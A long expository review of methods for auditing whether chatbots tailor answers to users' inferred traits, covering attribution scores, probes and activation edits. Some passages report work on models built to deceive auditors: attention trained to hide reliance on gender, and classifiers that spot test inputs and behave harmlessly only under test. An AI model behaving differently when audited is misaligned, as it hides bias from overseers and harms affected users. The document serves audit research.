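The model computes how probable the original answer would have been with one sentence removed from the prompt, without writing a new answer. A profile of 98 sentences takes 99 runs, one with each sentence removed and one with the full prompt. *Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level* measures the same kind of change in probability, but for a whole description of the user.

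ContextCite, the method Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, needs fewer runs because it deletes many sentences at once:

1. For each sentence, the software flips a coin to decide whether to keep it. It then computes the probability of the original answer. It does this 32 times.
2. It converts each probability into log-odds.
3. It fits a linear model, log-odds ≈ *b* + *w₁v₁* + … + *w_dv_d*, where *v_i* is 1 if sentence *i* stayed in and 0 if it didn't. The weights *w_i* are the attribution scores.

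The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets most of them to zero, which makes sense because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In theory, the number of runs needs to grow only in proportion to *k* log *d*, where *k* is the number of sentences that matter and *d* is the total number of sentences. In one of the researchers' examples, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

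The ContextCite paper checked its scores by deleting the top-scoring sentences and measuring how far the probability of the answer fell. It also tested whether the scores predicted the effect of new random deletions. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives tested, including leave-one-out. However, the texts were encyclopedia and news articles, not user profiles.

Both methods require the probability of a fixed answer. An outsider who has to sample answers needs about 100 of them to estimate a probability of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.05, so 32 deletions would take about 3,200 answers.

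### Dividing the effect among the parts

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the *N* parts of the prompt, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output, such as the log-odds of the answer, when only the parts in *S* remain. The score of part *i* is

φ*_i* = Σ [|*S*|! (*N* − |*S*| − 1)! / *N*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that doesn't contain *i*. This is the same as adding the parts to an empty prompt in random order, noting how much the output changes when part *i* arrives, and averaging over all orders. The scores add up to the total effect of all the parts.

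An exact calculation requires a run for every possible combination of parts, which is over a million for 20 sentences. A common shortcut, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear model to a sample of combinations, as ContextCite does. Unlike ContextCite, it gives more weight to prompts that keep nearly all or nearly none of the parts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the equal weighting they used in ContextCite identified influential sentences better, especially with few runs.

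*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids these runs by replacing the language model with a simpler predictor. It predicts each answer word from the prompt words whose preceding text resembles the text before the answer word. A prompt word can get credit only if it is identical to the answer word. This is useful for finding where the model copied a date or a name from, but of little use for detecting tailoring, because the word "woman" could never get credit for "118".

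### Gradients and attention

With white-box access, an auditor can score each token without deleting words from the prompt. The gradient measures how fast the answer's log probability changes when the numbers that represent a token change slightly. Adding up the gradient's absolute values across those numbers gives the token's score. This takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the model. But replacing "woman" with "man" changes the numbers more than slightly, so the gradient may not predict the effect of the swap.

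Another option is to use attention weights. Language models contain many attention heads, components that assign a weight to each earlier token when the model computes the next one. The average weight over all heads predicts the effect of deletions well for some models and badly for others. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore learn how much to rely on each head. In their method, AT2, the score of sentence *s_i* is

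Σ*_h* θ*_h* *A_h*(*s_i*),

where *A_h*(*s_i*) is the attention that head *h* gives to the sentence while the model writes the answer, and θ*_h* is the learned coefficient for that head. They choose the coefficients so that the scores predict the effects of random deletions in 2,000 training examples. AT2 was about as accurate as fitting a separate linear model to many deletions for each answer, and it consistently beat both gradients and average attention.

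| Method | Access | Model runs for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Probability of a fixed answer | One per part, plus one |
| ContextCite | Probability of a fixed answer | About 32 |
| Exact Shapley values | Probability of a fixed answer | 2 to the power of the number of parts |
| Gradients | Weights | One forward and one backward |
| AT2 | Attention weights | Less than one, after about 64,000 for training |

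Developers can also manipulate attention. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) trained models to give little attention to forbidden words, such as those that indicate gender, while still using them to make predictions. The resulting explanations misled people into thinking that a biased model did not rely on gender. Low attention to a word is therefore poor evidence that the model ignored it. The paper tested attention in general, not AT2, whose coefficients an auditor could relearn for each model.

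### Two cues for the same detail

Attribution scores can also mislead when nobody has manipulated the model. Suppose a profile contains the name "Maria" and the line "pronouns: she/her", and either one alone is enough to make the chatbot suggest $118,000 instead of $125,000. The effect is 1 if the chatbot suggests the lower figure and 0 if it suggests the higher one.

Deleting only the name or only the pronouns changes nothing, because the other cue remains. Leave-one-out therefore gives both cues a score of 0, although deleting both changes the answer completely. Shapley values average each cue's effect over the two orders in which the cues can be added. Whichever cue is added first changes the answer and the second has no further effect, so each gets a score of 0.5.

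A score of 0.5 is better than 0, but it is still ambiguous. Both cues would also score 0.5 if the chatbot gave the lower figure only when the prompt contained both. Deleting one cue would then change the answer completely, whereas in the original example it changes nothing.

Long profiles make the problem worse because they may reveal the user's sex in many places, for example by mentioning a husband, a pregnancy or a women's running club. The table shows each cue's score when any one cue is enough to change the answer. The linear fit uses coin-flip deletions like ContextCite's, but without the LASSO penalty, which would shrink the scores further.

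| | Two cues | Ten cues |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
| Linear fit | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Effect of deleting all the cues | 1 | 1 |

The linear fit nearly misses the effect because coin flips rarely delete all ten cues at once. The chance is 1 in 1,024 for each run, or about 3% over 32 runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when many sentences contain the same information, and suggest checking the scores against some additional deletions. If those deletions are also random, the check will probably miss the problem, because the answer would stay the same every time, as the scores predicted.

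An auditor should therefore delete all the cues to a detail together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows mathematically that a single group of correlated features is enough to make separate scores for each feature fail, while scores for whole groups can succeed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), a study of language models answering surveys as invented people, also adds up its Shapley values by group. It divides 31 attributes into country, social circumstances and personal values, because the attributes overlap and can stand in for one another. However, its scores show how well the attributes predict the answers across 14,000 personas, not what would happen if someone deleted an attribute from a prompt.

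Grouping also requires the auditor to know which sentences reveal the user's sex. A person or another model can label the obvious ones, but may miss subtler cues such as a hobby or a choice of words.

### What deletion leaves out

Even a correct score doesn't show what another user would have been told. Deleting the user's sex from a prompt leaves it unknown, while a swap test replaces it with the other sex, so the two can give different results. If a chatbot suggests $125,000 to men and to users whose sex it doesn't know, but $118,000 to women, deleting "man" from a man's profile changes nothing and the word scores 0. Replacing "man" with "woman" lowers the figure to $118,000, which shows that the answer does depend on his sex.

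Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the rest. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence changes who "he" refers to from Charlie to John. As in swap tests, an auditor needs a baseline, such as the scores of irrelevant sentences of similar length.

Writing style is harder to score because it is spread across the whole prompt. If a user writes in American English throughout, deleting one sentence leaves the style intact, and deleting all of them removes the question. Scoring single words doesn't solve this. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that word scores predicted the effect of deletions less well than sentence scores did, possibly because an answer can depend on many words and words depend on one another more than sentences do. Rewriting the whole prompt in another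 style tests the effect of style more directly.

A personal detail can also affect a recommendation through what the model wrote earlier in its answer. Suppose a chatbot writes that the user, as a woman, may value flexibility over pay, and then recommends $118,000. If the auditor scores only the figure and leaves the earlier sentence in place, her sex may appear to have no effect. The auditor has to score the whole answer, including any written reasoning, or remove the detail from the prompt and have the model write the whole answer again.

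Finally, a memory system may have selected part of the prompt before the model received it. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests personalization with such a system. A router first determines whether a question needs saved memories, and a search then adds the three most similar to the question. When the system also has a user profile, both steps use the profile and the question. The user's sex could therefore affect which memories the model receives. Deleting it from the finished prompt would leave those memories in place, so an auditor has to delete it from the profile and rerun the whole system.

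### A proof that some scores can be no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, a paper that appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2024, prove a limit for a large class of attribution methods. The class includes Shapley-based methods and integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one. These methods have two properties:

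- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of reference inputs.
- Linearity: if the output is a sum of separate effects, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own effect.

A simple case shows why completeness causes trouble. Suppose two models each recommend a salary based only on age, and the reference inputs are all users. Because age is the only feature, completeness requires the score for a 45-year-old to equal her recommended salary minus the average recommendation. The first model lowers its recommendation by $1,000 for every year of age between 40 and 50. The second recommends the same salary to everyone in that range.

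| | Figure at 45 | Average over all users | Score for age | Would the figure differ at 46? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | $118,000 | $118,000 | $0 | Yes |
| Second model | $118,000 | $125,000 | −$7,000 | No |

The score depends on how the model treats users of very different ages, not on how it treats users close to 45. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behavior near the input and any score, some model shows that behavior and gets that score. In the worst case, a test that uses only the score to tell two behaviors apart is therefore no better than guessing. Its rates of correctly identifying each behavior add up to at most 1, which a coin flip already achieves.

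The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously and that some of the reference inputs lie outside the range in question. It also assumes that the model is flexible enough to combine any behavior inside that range with many different behaviors outside it, as neural networks usually are. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the same proof would work for features with a limited number of values, as long as there are more than a few. A sentence that is either present or absent has only two, so the theorem doesn't directly cover Shapley scores for deleted sentences, but the two-cue example shows that those scores can also be ambiguous.

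The theorem also does not show that every score is wrong in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested small neural networks on five datasets of tables and three of images. SHAP, a widely used Shapley-based method, and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all of the tests. Simpler methods such as gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but not on the images.

The theorem doesn't cover leave-one-out, because leave-one-out scores don't have to add up to the total effect. In the two-cue example, they add up to 0, while the total effect is 1. Leave-one-out correctly measures only what happens when one part is missing. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that if a model's output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 direct queries are enough to detect a dependence on ten features more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This supports testing the change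 of interest directly, as a swap test does.

### Models that behave differently under test

A company could also build a model to pass this kind of audit. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how, using simple classifiers instead of language models. LIME and SHAP both change features of an input and measure how the output changes. The altered inputs often look unlike real data, so a separate classifier can learn to recognize them. The paper's system applied a discriminatory rule to inputs that looked real and a harmless rule to all others.

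Slack and colleagues tested the system on data about criminal defendants, crime rates in US communities, and loan applicants. The discriminatory rule used only race for the first two and only gender for the third. They report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important for any of the test cases.

A similar problem can occur in a chatbot without anyone intending it. A profile with half its sentences missing is unusual, and a model may respond to it in unusual ways. A swapped profile looks like an ordinary user's, which makes a swap test harder for the model to recognize and its results more relevant to real use.

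### What the model already knows

A low score can also mean that the model could answer without the text. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four methods, including ContextCite and TokenShapley, on three models. They trained each model further on a set of cybersecurity documents, then used 1,987 questions, each with three passages from those documents and three from documents the model had not seen.

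The extra training changed which passages scored highest. The rankings from before and after had an agreement of only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. The researchers also used the scores to guess whether the model had already learned a passage's content. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Trinh and colleagues count the changed rankings as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. For an audit of dependence, however, a lower score can be correct. If the model can now supply a fact without the passage, deleting the passage leaves the answer unchanged, but it would be wrong to conclude that the fact played no role. The study didn't test personal details, but something similar could happen if a model has learned to treat nurses as women by default. Deleting "she is a woman" from a nurse's profile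 might then change nothing, even if a male nurse would get different advice.

### An "attribution score" that measures something else

Wang and colleagues also report a "personalization attribution score", which comes from a judge model, GPT-5.1, rather than from deleting or changing anything. The judge reads the user's profile, any conversation history and the response, then gives a 1 if one of the user's preferences clearly shaped the response and a 0 if not. The reported score is the share of responses that received a 1. The judge doesn't see what the model would have written without the profile, so the score measures how visible the influence is in the text.

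The difference matters for GPT-5.4 mini, which scored only 0.02 when it had a profile. On a separate scale, where 100 means that the user's preferences had no effect on the response, adding the profile lowered its result from 99.5 to 64.6. For that scale, the judge compared each response with one written without personal information. An auditor who saw only the score of 0.02 would have concluded that the profile hardly mattered. Wang and colleagues interpret the low score as a sign of implicit influence. In a swap test, they reversed the preference in the profile, and 94.8% of the responses moved to the opposite side.

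No one appears to have published a test of whether attribution scores can certify that an answer is *not* tailored to the user. In the most encouraging related result, ContextCite ranked an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a text as the most influential part more than 95% of the time. But that result covers only cases where the attack had succeeded and a single passage was responsible. To certify an answer, we would need to know how often every score stays low even though the answer depends on the user, including when the cues are weak, repeated or spread across the profile.

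## Probes: what the model represents about its user

Cues that each barely affect an answer can still combine into a clear internal representation of who the user is. An auditor with white-box access can look for this representation by training a probe on the model's activations. In the salary example, a probe could show that the activations distinguish women from men before the model writes a figure, but not whether the figure depends on that information.

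### Training and testing a probe

The auditor starts with conversations that have a label, such as "woman" or "man". The language model processes each one, and the software saves the activations at one layer and one token. In a model with 8 billion parameters, that typically means 4,096 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant, then

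P(woman) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*))).

Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, without changing the language model. For a trait with more than two groups, the probe has one list of weights for each group.

When there are more activations than conversations, a linear probe can almost always fit its training labels perfectly, even random ones. The auditor therefore reports the probe's accuracy on conversations left out of training. That accuracy has to be higher than the accuracy of always guessing the most common group.

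What a probe measures also depends on which token's activations it reads. Some researchers add an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and save the activations at its end. The model is then about to name a gender, so the probe measures what the model would answer if someone asked. Activations at the end of the user's own message are closer to those the model uses when it starts its salary advice.

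### High scores on invented users

In an influential 2024 study, Yida Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, then trained probes on the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. Probes placed after a question about the user reached accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, while those at the end of the user's message reached 0.91 to 0.96. The researchers took this as evidence that the chatbot builds an internal model of its user. In a 2025 follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues report similar representations in several open-weight chatbots and warn that confounding variables make the analysis delicate.

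According to *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025), one confounder is that the invented users revealed their traits mostly through stereotypes, so the data can't separate the effect of a stereotype from that of a stated trait. Neplenbroek et al. trained their own probes on short introductions that either stated a trait ("I am a 16-year-old") or contained no personal information, with "no information" as a possible answer. Accuracy reached 100% in all three models. Since the introductions named the trait, this shows little more than that the activations preserve a word from the text.

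In their next experiment, the user gave an introduction without personal details, then talked about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits for six rounds. The probe on Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian in 7.4% of conversations when the topics were neutral and in 98.8% when they were stereotypically Asian, such as miso soup. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from zero to 24.6%. Yet when the user asked directly about the user's own race or another trait, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers, so an auditor who relied on direct questions would have found almost nothing. Indirect requests sometimes revealed more. For example, when the user asked for a story about a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

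The probes were trained only on introductions, so six rounds of conversation about food and hobbies differed from their training data. In neutral conversations, the age probes for Llama and Gemma drifted toward "child", although nothing suggested that the user was one. Comparing stereotypical conversations with neutral ones removes some of this error, but a mention of miso soup might still shift the activations toward Asia regardless of who the user is.

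Viegas (2024), who worked on the 2024 probes, illustrated the same problem in a talk with the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" The probe predicts a wealthy user, but it may be detecting an attribute of the words rather than the person. An auditor could test this with "My boss owns a Rolls-Royce". If the prediction stays at "wealthy", the probe is responding to the words. Other single-feature edits, such as adding an emoji or changing a "cheap" hotel to a "five-star" one, show what else affects the prediction. As in a swap test, the auditor should compare each shift with that from a harmless rewording of the same size.

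### What the text gives away without the model

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score has no fixed meaning and needs two reference points. The floor is the accuracy that a classifier can reach from a simple description of the input, without the language model. The ceiling is the best accuracy that anyone could reach from the full input. The difference between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

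*U* = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In principle, no probe can exceed the ceiling. The model computes its activations from the input, so they can't contain more information about the user than the input does.

Garg trained a baseline classifier for the 2024 probes on the same invented conversations, using only the frequencies of words, word pairs and short letter sequences.

| Trait | Most common group | Floor (text alone) | Probe after a question about the user | Probe at the end of the user's message |
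|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The probes did about as well as a program that counts words. That program still scored 0.91 to 0.98 when given only the user's side of the conversation, so the cues were in what the invented users wrote.

For gender, the floor is 0.92. Garg sets the ceiling to 1 because it can't be estimated here, which leaves a headroom of 0.08. The better probe reached 0.94, so

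*U* = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25.

Garg reports a *U* of 0.27, calculated from unrounded figures. The probe therefore seems to recover about a quarter of what the word counts miss, but the floor has a 95% confidence interval of 0.89 to 0.94. As the floor rises across that range, *U* falls from 0.45 to zero. Because the floor leaves so little room for improvement, Garg prefers to compare the accuracies directly. The accuracies of all four better probes lie within the floor's interval.

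Garg also trained the word-count classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's. Its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, which Garg attributes partly to differences in the two models' writing styles. For gender, the evidence for this is weak, because a classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations also reached only 0.77, so those conversations were harder to classify. For age and socioeconomic status, training on GPT-3.5's conversations instead of Llama-2-Chat's lowered accuracy by 5 and 7 percentage points.

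Garg concludes that these accuracies can't establish that the model represents its user, but they don't rule it out either. A better test would use conversations that reveal the trait through meaning instead of typical vocabulary. For example, a model that has learned when the Berlin Wall fell can infer a user's age from "I left school the year the Berlin Wall fell", while a classifier that only counts words would need training examples that pair the phrase with an age. Probes can pass this kind of test. When predicting the coordinates of places around the world, the spelling of the name alone explained 61% of the variation, while a probe on Llama-2-70B explained 91%, which closes 77% of the gap between spelling alone and perfect prediction.

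Headroom can also disappear when a conversation reveals little about the user. A question about cooking pasta may contain nothing that indicates the user's age, so no method could find it there. The probes that Neplenbroek and colleagues trained on real conversations may be weak for this reason.

A high score from word counting alone does not rule out tailoring. If the words in a prompt are enough to identify the user as a woman, the model can use those words directly. Garg's result weakens the claim that the model works out who the user is, but the salary figure it gives her may still depend on her sex.

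### Controls for the probe and the network

A probe can also score well because of its own flexibility. A standard check is to shuffle the labels, which breaks any real connection with the activations, and train the same probe again. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) did this with written profiles of 1,500 users and a probe for the genre each user reviewed most. The probe did worse than always guessing "romance", the most common genre, which would have been right 53.0% of the time. But it was right 44.9% of the time with the real labels and 40.6% with shuffled ones, so an audit that reported only the shuffled-label comparison would have made a useless probe look weakly successful.

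Another control replaces the trained language model with a network that has random weights. Its activations still vary with the words in the text, and Garg cites earlier research in which probes on such networks reached high accuracy. If a probe for the user's sex did nearly as well on a random network, its accuracy on the trained model would be poor evidence of anything that model had learned.

Searching for the best place to put a probe inflates the result further. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) tested whether groups with similar answers in US opinion surveys also had similar activations when they were described to Mistral-7B. Picking the best of 1,024 attention heads could produce a correlation of about 0.34 to 0.46 from pure noise. The real correlations were higher for all six pairs of traits in the study, but an auditor who reported only the best head could easily have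 mistaken a chance correlation of 0.4 for a finding. It is safer to choose the probe's location on one set of conversations and measure its accuracy on another.

Robbani also checked whether the similarities came from the wording of the labels, since people in adjacent age groups tend to have both similar opinions and similar labels. Label similarity alone correlated with the survey data at 0.21 to 0.64. With that influence removed, one attention head still had correlations of 0.35 to 0.59 for five of the six pairs of traits. For race combined with religion, the remaining correlation was no longer statistically significant.

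### What the user is and what the model assumes

A probe trained on users' real traits can also miss what the answer depended on, because the model may have guessed those traits wrong. Suppose a woman asks about car engines and the chatbot takes her for a man, so it recommends $125,000. A perfect probe for her real sex would predict "woman", even though the figure depended on the chatbot's guess that she was a man.

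In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a 2025 study from the research organization Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues take their labels from the model's behavior. They ask the model follow-up questions, such as where to renew a driver's license, whose answers expose its assumptions about the user. If the model names an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan, which they call a revealed belief. They then train a copy of the language model to take in activations and answer questions about the user in words.

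On real conversations from PRISM, this decoder's answers for Llama 3.1 8B matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time and the revealed belief 73% of the time. The decoder predicted the revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on users' actual gender did, so a standard probe can underestimate how much the activations reveal about the model's assumptions.

The 73% figure applies only to gender, to one model, and to conversations in which two different prompts had revealed the same assumption. The researchers couldn't find suitable prompts for other traits or for the 70-billion-parameter model. For example, when they requested a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, so what looks like the model's belief about the user can be a product of the prompt.

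Asking the model to name the user's gender takes less work than using the decoder, but it was less accurate in the larger model. That model's answers matched the user's actual gender 26% of the time when the question was open and 6% of the time when it was multiple-choice, compared with 47% for the decoder.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, still use the model's own answers as labels, but extract them with more care. For 13 traits, the model answers multiple-choice questions about the user several times with the options in different positions, and the researchers average the probabilities. They then train two small maps, *A* and *B*, between the activations and a list of 128 numbers:

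1. The first copy of the model processes the conversation, and *A* compresses its activations *h* into the list *v* = *Ah*.
2. A second copy sees only a question about the user, and the software adds *Bv* to its activations.
3. Training adjusts *A* and *B* until the second copy gives the same probabilities as the model that saw the conversation.

The second copy has no other information about the conversation, so the 128 numbers have to contain whatever information produces the model's answers about the user. Probes on these numbers predicted those answers almost as well as probes on the full activations, with F1 scores within 4% in all three models.

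Holmov and colleagues also trained probes on explicit statements about the user, as *Reading Between the Prompts* did. These probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar statements but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72. The two tests differed in both the type of text and the correct label, which was the trait the user had stated in the first test and the trait the model guessed in the second. Even so, a near-perfect score on explicit statements is a bad guide to how a probe will perform on natural conversations.

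The average user in Holmov and colleagues' data came out as male, European, middle-income and apolitical, though with limited confidence on those traits. Such a default could explain why deleting "man" from a profile might leave the salary figure unchanged while replacing it with "woman" lowers it. Holmov and colleagues acknowledge that the default depends on the conversations in their data. Their labels share a limitation with direct questioning, since a model's answers to questions about the user may differ from the assumptions behind its advice.

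*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces a model's guesses about its user to individual neurons, but has a similar limitation. It makes the guesses explicit by having the model fill in fields such as gender in an imaginary Wikipedia entry about the user. The neurons that produce those answers aren't necessarily the ones that affect a salary figure.

### Finding traits that nobody thought to test

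Of these methods, only Choi and colleagues' decoder works without a list of traits chosen in advance, and it still needs a question. In the Anthropic study *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) have one model describe a set of activations in words and another reconstruct the activations from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction and uses no labels for the user's traits, but the descriptions can still mention a user's gender or occupation.

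The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user even before the word "vodka" appeared in the message, a detail that a probe for age, sex or education would have missed. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

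The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text. Broad themes are more reliable than specific details, and claims that recur over several tokens are more likely to be true. An auditor can treat a recurring mention of the user's sex as a reason to run a swap test, but a single mention may be false. If the descriptions never mention the user's sex, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it, because the reconstructions captured only about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

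### From a probe's accuracy to a gap in the answers

A simple model shows how a probe's accuracy relates to tailoring. Suppose a chatbot classifies every user as a woman or a man, is right with probability *a* for both, and recommends *D* dollars more when it classifies the user as a man. Men get the higher figure with probability *a* and women with probability 1 − *a*, so the average gap is

gap = (2*a* − 1) × *D*.

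| Accuracy of the model's guess (*a*) | Gap if *D* = $0 | Gap if *D* = $7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | $0 | $700 |
| 94% | $0 | $6,160 |

At best, a probe estimates *a* but not *D*, so it could be 94% accurate even if the model doesn't tailor its answers at all. A chatbot could infer from earlier messages that one user earns ten times as much as another and still recommend almost the same salary to both.

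Robbani's experiments suggest that such cases exist. Mistral-7B's activations reflected real differences of opinion between groups, and a probe on a single attention head came 21% to 31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers did. Yet replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the model's predictions by less than 2% of their average error. The traits that most clearly affected the answers were among those the activations represented least accurately. The study asked the model to predict how groups answer surveys, so it doesn't show how much identity matters when a user wants advice. Testing that requires either a swap test or an intervention on the activations.

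A probe that fails is just as hard to interpret. In the table, a guess that is right only 55% of the time still produces an average gap of $700, and any user the chatbot takes for a woman loses the full $7,000. A probe with that accuracy would look like a near-failure, and in a small sample its accuracy might not differ significantly from chance.

A linear probe can also miss information that the model represents clearly. Garg's re-analysis includes a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe for whether a square was black, white or empty was right 74% of the time, below the 80% floor. A linear probe reached 99% when the squares were instead labeled "mine", "theirs" or "empty" from the viewpoint of the player about to move. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other, so the first probe missed information that the model had. Similarly,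 a probe for "over 40" might fail in a model that represents whether a user is old for a particular job. The information could also be at a different layer or token from the one the auditor chose.

Answers can also differ between groups when the model does not represent which group a user belongs to. For example, younger users might get lower salary figures only because they talk about job searches more often.

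## Changing the model's internal picture of the user

*Representation Without Control* (2026) points out that a probe can detect information that has no causal connection to the output. To find out whether the salary figure depends on what the probe found, an auditor has to change the activations and see whether the figure changes. The auditor is then trying to set the user's background inside the model, which Jin and colleagues thought in 2024 was not yet possible.

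### Copying, adding and removing

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. The auditor runs the woman's prompt and saves the activations at one layer, then runs the man's prompt and replaces the activations at that layer with the saved ones. If the man's figure drops from $125,000 to $118,000, something in the copied activations is enough to lower it. Copying a whole layer transfers every difference between the two prompts, including differences in wording, so auditors often edit only one direction in the activations.

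To find a direction *d*, the auditor averages the activations over many men's prompts and many women's prompts and subtracts one average from the other. Steering adds a multiple of this direction to the activations *h*:

*h′* = *h* + α*d*.

Direction ablation instead removes the part of the activations that lies along the direction. If *v* is the direction scaled to length 1, then

*h′* = *h* − α(*v* · *h*)*v*.

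The number *v* · *h* is the component of the activations along the direction, and ablation with a strength α of 1 sets it to zero. Suppose this component averages 5 for women and 1 for men. The edits then have these effects:

| Edit | Woman's component | Man's component |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 |
| Copy the other user's component | 1 | 5 |
| Steer toward "man", strength 1 | 1 | −3 |
| Steer toward "man", strength 40 | −155 | −159 |
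| Ablation, strength 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablation, strength 5 | −20 | −4 |
| Set to the midpoint | 3 | 3 |

In this example, ablation sets the component to zero, which makes both users look slightly more male than the average man. A strength of 5 pushes the woman's value far beyond that of any real man. Setting the component to the midpoint, a method called affine concept editing, avoids both problems.

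Any edit can disturb the model, regardless of what its direction represents. The auditor therefore needs to compare the effect of editing the user direction with the effect of an edit of the same size in a random direction. This comparison serves the same purpose as a paraphrase baseline in a swap test.

### Matched conversations about movies

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, studied users who never state who they are. They had GPT-4o write conversations for 50 scenarios, each in several versions on the same topics. One version contained cues to a race, gender or age group, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or the slang "no cap", and another replaced the cues with neutral remarks. Every conversation ended with a request for five movies.

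The researchers measured how much the plot summaries of the recommended movies differed between the two versions. They also had GPT-4o judge which movies were associated with the group in question, such as Spike Lee films for Black users. A human annotator agreed with 80% of these labels overall and 93% of the labels for race.

The cues changed the recommendations for four to seven of the nine groups, depending on the model. Cues that the user was Black or a child had an effect in all five models, while cues that the user was White had no effect in any of them.

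To find the layers that mattered, Yan and colleagues copied the activations at the last token from the run with cues into the neutral run, one layer at a time. They scored each layer by how close this brought the probabilities for the next token to those of the run with cues:

score = 1 − JSD(patched, cued) / JSD(neutral, cued).

If the neutral and cued runs differ by 0.20 and patching reduces the difference to 0.05, the score is 0.75. At the last layer the score is always close to 1, because the model computes its output from those activations. A high score there isn't evidence that the model represents anything about the user.

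At the ten best layers, the researchers measured how much the activations differed with and without cues. The difference was often larger in conversations where the recommendations changed more. The highest correlation was 0.87, for cues that the user was Asian in Llama 3 8B. For cues that the user was White, which had no significant effect on any model, the correlation with the change in plot summaries never exceeded 0.34. This contrast is less informative than it looks, because a correlation is usually weak when one of the two quantities hardly varies.

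Even a correlation of 0.87 doesn't show that the model inferred the user's identity. If a user talks about Korean food, the model might recommend Korean films because of the topic, and more such talk would change both the activations and the recommendations. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two explanations.

### Removing the cues' influence

The researchers then ran direction ablation on three of the models, using conversations with cues to two characteristics at once. They used three pairs of characteristics and targeted each characteristic in a pair separately, which made 18 settings across the three models. They tried ablation strengths from 0.5 to 5 and picked the one that most reduced the share of movies associated with the targeted characteristic.

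This share fell significantly in 7 of the 18 settings. The removal left movies associated with the other characteristic unaffected in only three of those seven. The table shows those three and two less selective cases, with changes in percentage points.

| Model | Cues present | Removed | Target, strength 1 | Target, best strength | Other characteristic, best strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Race, gender | Gender | −0.9 | −16.9 | +0.4 |
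| Mistral 7B | Gender, age | Gender | −0.5 | −3.9 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Race, gender | Race | −1.7 | −3.0 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Race, age | Race | −5.9 | −13.0 | −10.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | Gender, age | Gender | +1.8 | −3.0 | −12.8 |

Only strength 1 removes the component exactly, and none of the three selective results was significant at that strength. Mistral's drop of 16.9 points came at strength 5, which reverses the component and makes it four times as large. The drop shows that reversing and enlarging the component changes the model's recommendations, but it is weaker evidence that the component's ordinary value had produced the original ones.

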